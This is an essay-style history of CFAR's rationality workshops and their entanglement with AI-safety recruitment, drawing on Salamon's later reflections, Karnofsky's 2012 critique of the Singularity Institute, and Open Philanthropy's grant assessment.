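A reader of *Comment reply* asked how clearly CFAR had told people that it combined rationality training with "AI-Safety evangelism". Salamon answered that this had varied by year.

In 2011 the Singularity Institute was open about its concern with existential risk. The minicamp announcement had the term in its title, three scheduled sessions covered the subject, and Salamon explained why the institute was paying. In 2012 applicants could still see that the institute was running the camps. Salamon had planned to leave existential risk to optional private meetings that year, although she later remembered "a class or two on AI safety". The plan may have changed, or she may have been thinking of something optional.

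After those camps, the official programme no longer included AI. At the same time, CFAR began looking for people who had never heard of LessWrong, starting with the entrepreneurs' workshop in November 2012. These newcomers were the least likely to know about the connection with AI, and they would not have learned about it in the official classes.

CFAR had a reasonable argument for leaving AI out. A class on planning can be useful whatever the teacher thinks about AI, and people who came for one might have resented a lecture on human extinction. The staff also disagreed about how important the subject was.

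But the motive still affected the participants. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon writes that she was frightened about AI all the time and judged too narrowly which participants deserved her attention. She favoured those who might do good work on AI safety, which for her meant being good at mathematics or computer science and thinking much as MIRI did. She also favoured people who might donate, organise other participants or spread the community's ideas. She had less time for people whose unfamiliar skills CFAR might have learned from. She was describing the whole period from 2012 to 2020, so this may not apply equally to the first camps.

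Salamon also thought CFAR should have chosen a better name and written clearer appeals, so that people would not expect it to improve everybody's reasoning. She did not think this impression was accidental, because people had given CFAR more praise and money when it sounded as if it would "do all the things". CFAR did not start to advertise a mission that explicitly combined rationality for its own sake with existential risk until late 2016.

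### Karnofsky's criticism

In May 2012, the month of the first paid minicamp, Karnofsky explained in detail why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He rejected its plan for dealing with AI even though he considered existential risk a promising cause for donors and had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little in them.

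He thought that an all-powerful AI would probably cause a disaster even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was friendly. He wanted researchers to consider AI that works like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver. Muehlhauser replied that such tools could have hidden dangers too, and that somebody would eventually build an AI that acted by itself.

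Karnofsky's response was a problem for the idea that better reasoning would lead people to the institute's conclusions, whether or not he was right. He had already absorbed much of what the camps taught and agreed that the subject mattered, but still thought the institute's approach was more likely to increase the danger than reduce it. The institute could have blamed a remaining flaw in his reasoning, but if it explained every disagreement this way, no criticism could count as evidence against its conclusions.

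Karnofsky saw no good evidence that the institute's staff and supporters were more rational than other people, although they often wrote as if they were. He argued that their essays about rationality did not prove it, just as enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player would not prove that the writer could play. He would have been more impressed by successful companies, major prizes, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He also cited the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, as a sign of poor hiring or weak financial controls.

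He expected overconfidence to do practical harm. If the institute believed that people rejected its arguments because they were less rational, it would have little reason to improve the arguments and would tend to hire people who already agreed with it. He suggested that the institute might be teaching rationality to win support for its mission, which would make it even more important to test whether its views came from superior reasoning.

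Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's staff, himself included, had often overestimated themselves, though he still thought they were more rational than most people. He also conceded that its leaders had been irrational about building the organisation. He disagreed with Karnofsky's measure of rationality because cognitive scientists do not use the word to mean success. A person can make the best possible decision with the evidence available and still fail through bad luck.

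Luck can explain the results of one person or one decision. Over many people and many years, however, good and bad luck should partly cancel out, so a group of unusually good decision-makers should have some visible success. Karnofsky's test was crude, but the institute had no better evidence to offer.

A LessWrong reader suggested that both men were partly right because there were two kinds of mistake. Psychologists study errors that are easy to demonstrate, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence an estimate of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Few people's lives go badly because of such errors. The reader thought LessWrong users were good at avoiding these errors but made more important practical mistakes, for example in running an organisation. Karnofsky, the reader thought, was better at avoiding those. If so, a course based mainly on famous experiments could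 improve students' test scores without making them much better at reducing existential risk.

### What happened later

The best evidence that CFAR affected work on existential risk concerns the people it brought together. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, recommended granting CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. It believed that CFAR's workshops had played a significant part in founding the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. It based this belief on conversations with CFAR and comments by the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders.

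This supports the hope that camps would find organisers, and Tegmark was in a good position to know what had helped. It is less clear whether the founders would have met or acted without the workshops, which may also have helped more through introductions than through lessons in reasoning.

Open Philanthropy also thought that a summer programme CFAR ran in 2015 had recruited researchers for MIRI. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that this recruitment might be quite valuable. After it finished evaluating MIRI, it greatly lowered its estimate, though it remained very unsure. Recruiting researchers reduces existential risk only if their research does. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about CFAR's management and had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years.

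Salamon was more critical of the teaching itself. In *Comment reply* she concluded that CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with difficult problems such as AI risk. Her explanation, which she called guesswork, was that CFAR had judged its lessons largely by whether staff found them convincing and whether students liked them and seemed to change, and had paid too little attention to whether the lessons helped anyone make progress on problems in the outside world.

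She had hoped that concern about AI would correct this, because people who want to prevent a catastrophe need techniques that work. But the staff would need years to learn whether a technique had reduced the danger. They could see much sooner whether it had persuaded someone to work on AI safety or to trust MIRI, and these results influenced what they taught.

Her main example was "internal double crux", a technique she developed after the founding period. Participants spent about 90 minutes holding a conversation between what they believed in the abstract and what they really expected to happen, trying to reach a view they could fully accept. Salamon based it partly on how mathematicians question a proof until they see why it is true. She then featured it prominently in some workshops, largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

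After using the technique with Salamon, a man who had burnt out while working on AI safety stopped worrying about burning out again and returned to the work. About a year later he burnt out again. Salamon knew of several similar cases and came to suspect that people often used the technique to talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. One reader reported the opposite experience, saying the technique had taught them to listen to the less verbal parts of their mind.

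Several readers also thought Salamon's account of CFAR was too gloomy. One said that CFAR had got quite far, and blamed some of its problems on the San Francisco Bay Area, where it was unusually easy to gain money and influence by persuading people. Salamon agreed that CFAR had achieved real things, including several useful techniques and connections between many people who were glad to have met.

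CFAR resumed its workshops in 2025 after a break of several years. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon writes that it no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety or persuade them to support particular AI policies. It also no longer asks staff or participants to make sacrifices because the work might somehow help with AI. The workshop that November lost about $28,400. If CFAR cannot support itself under the new approach, she plans to close it rather than return to the old one.
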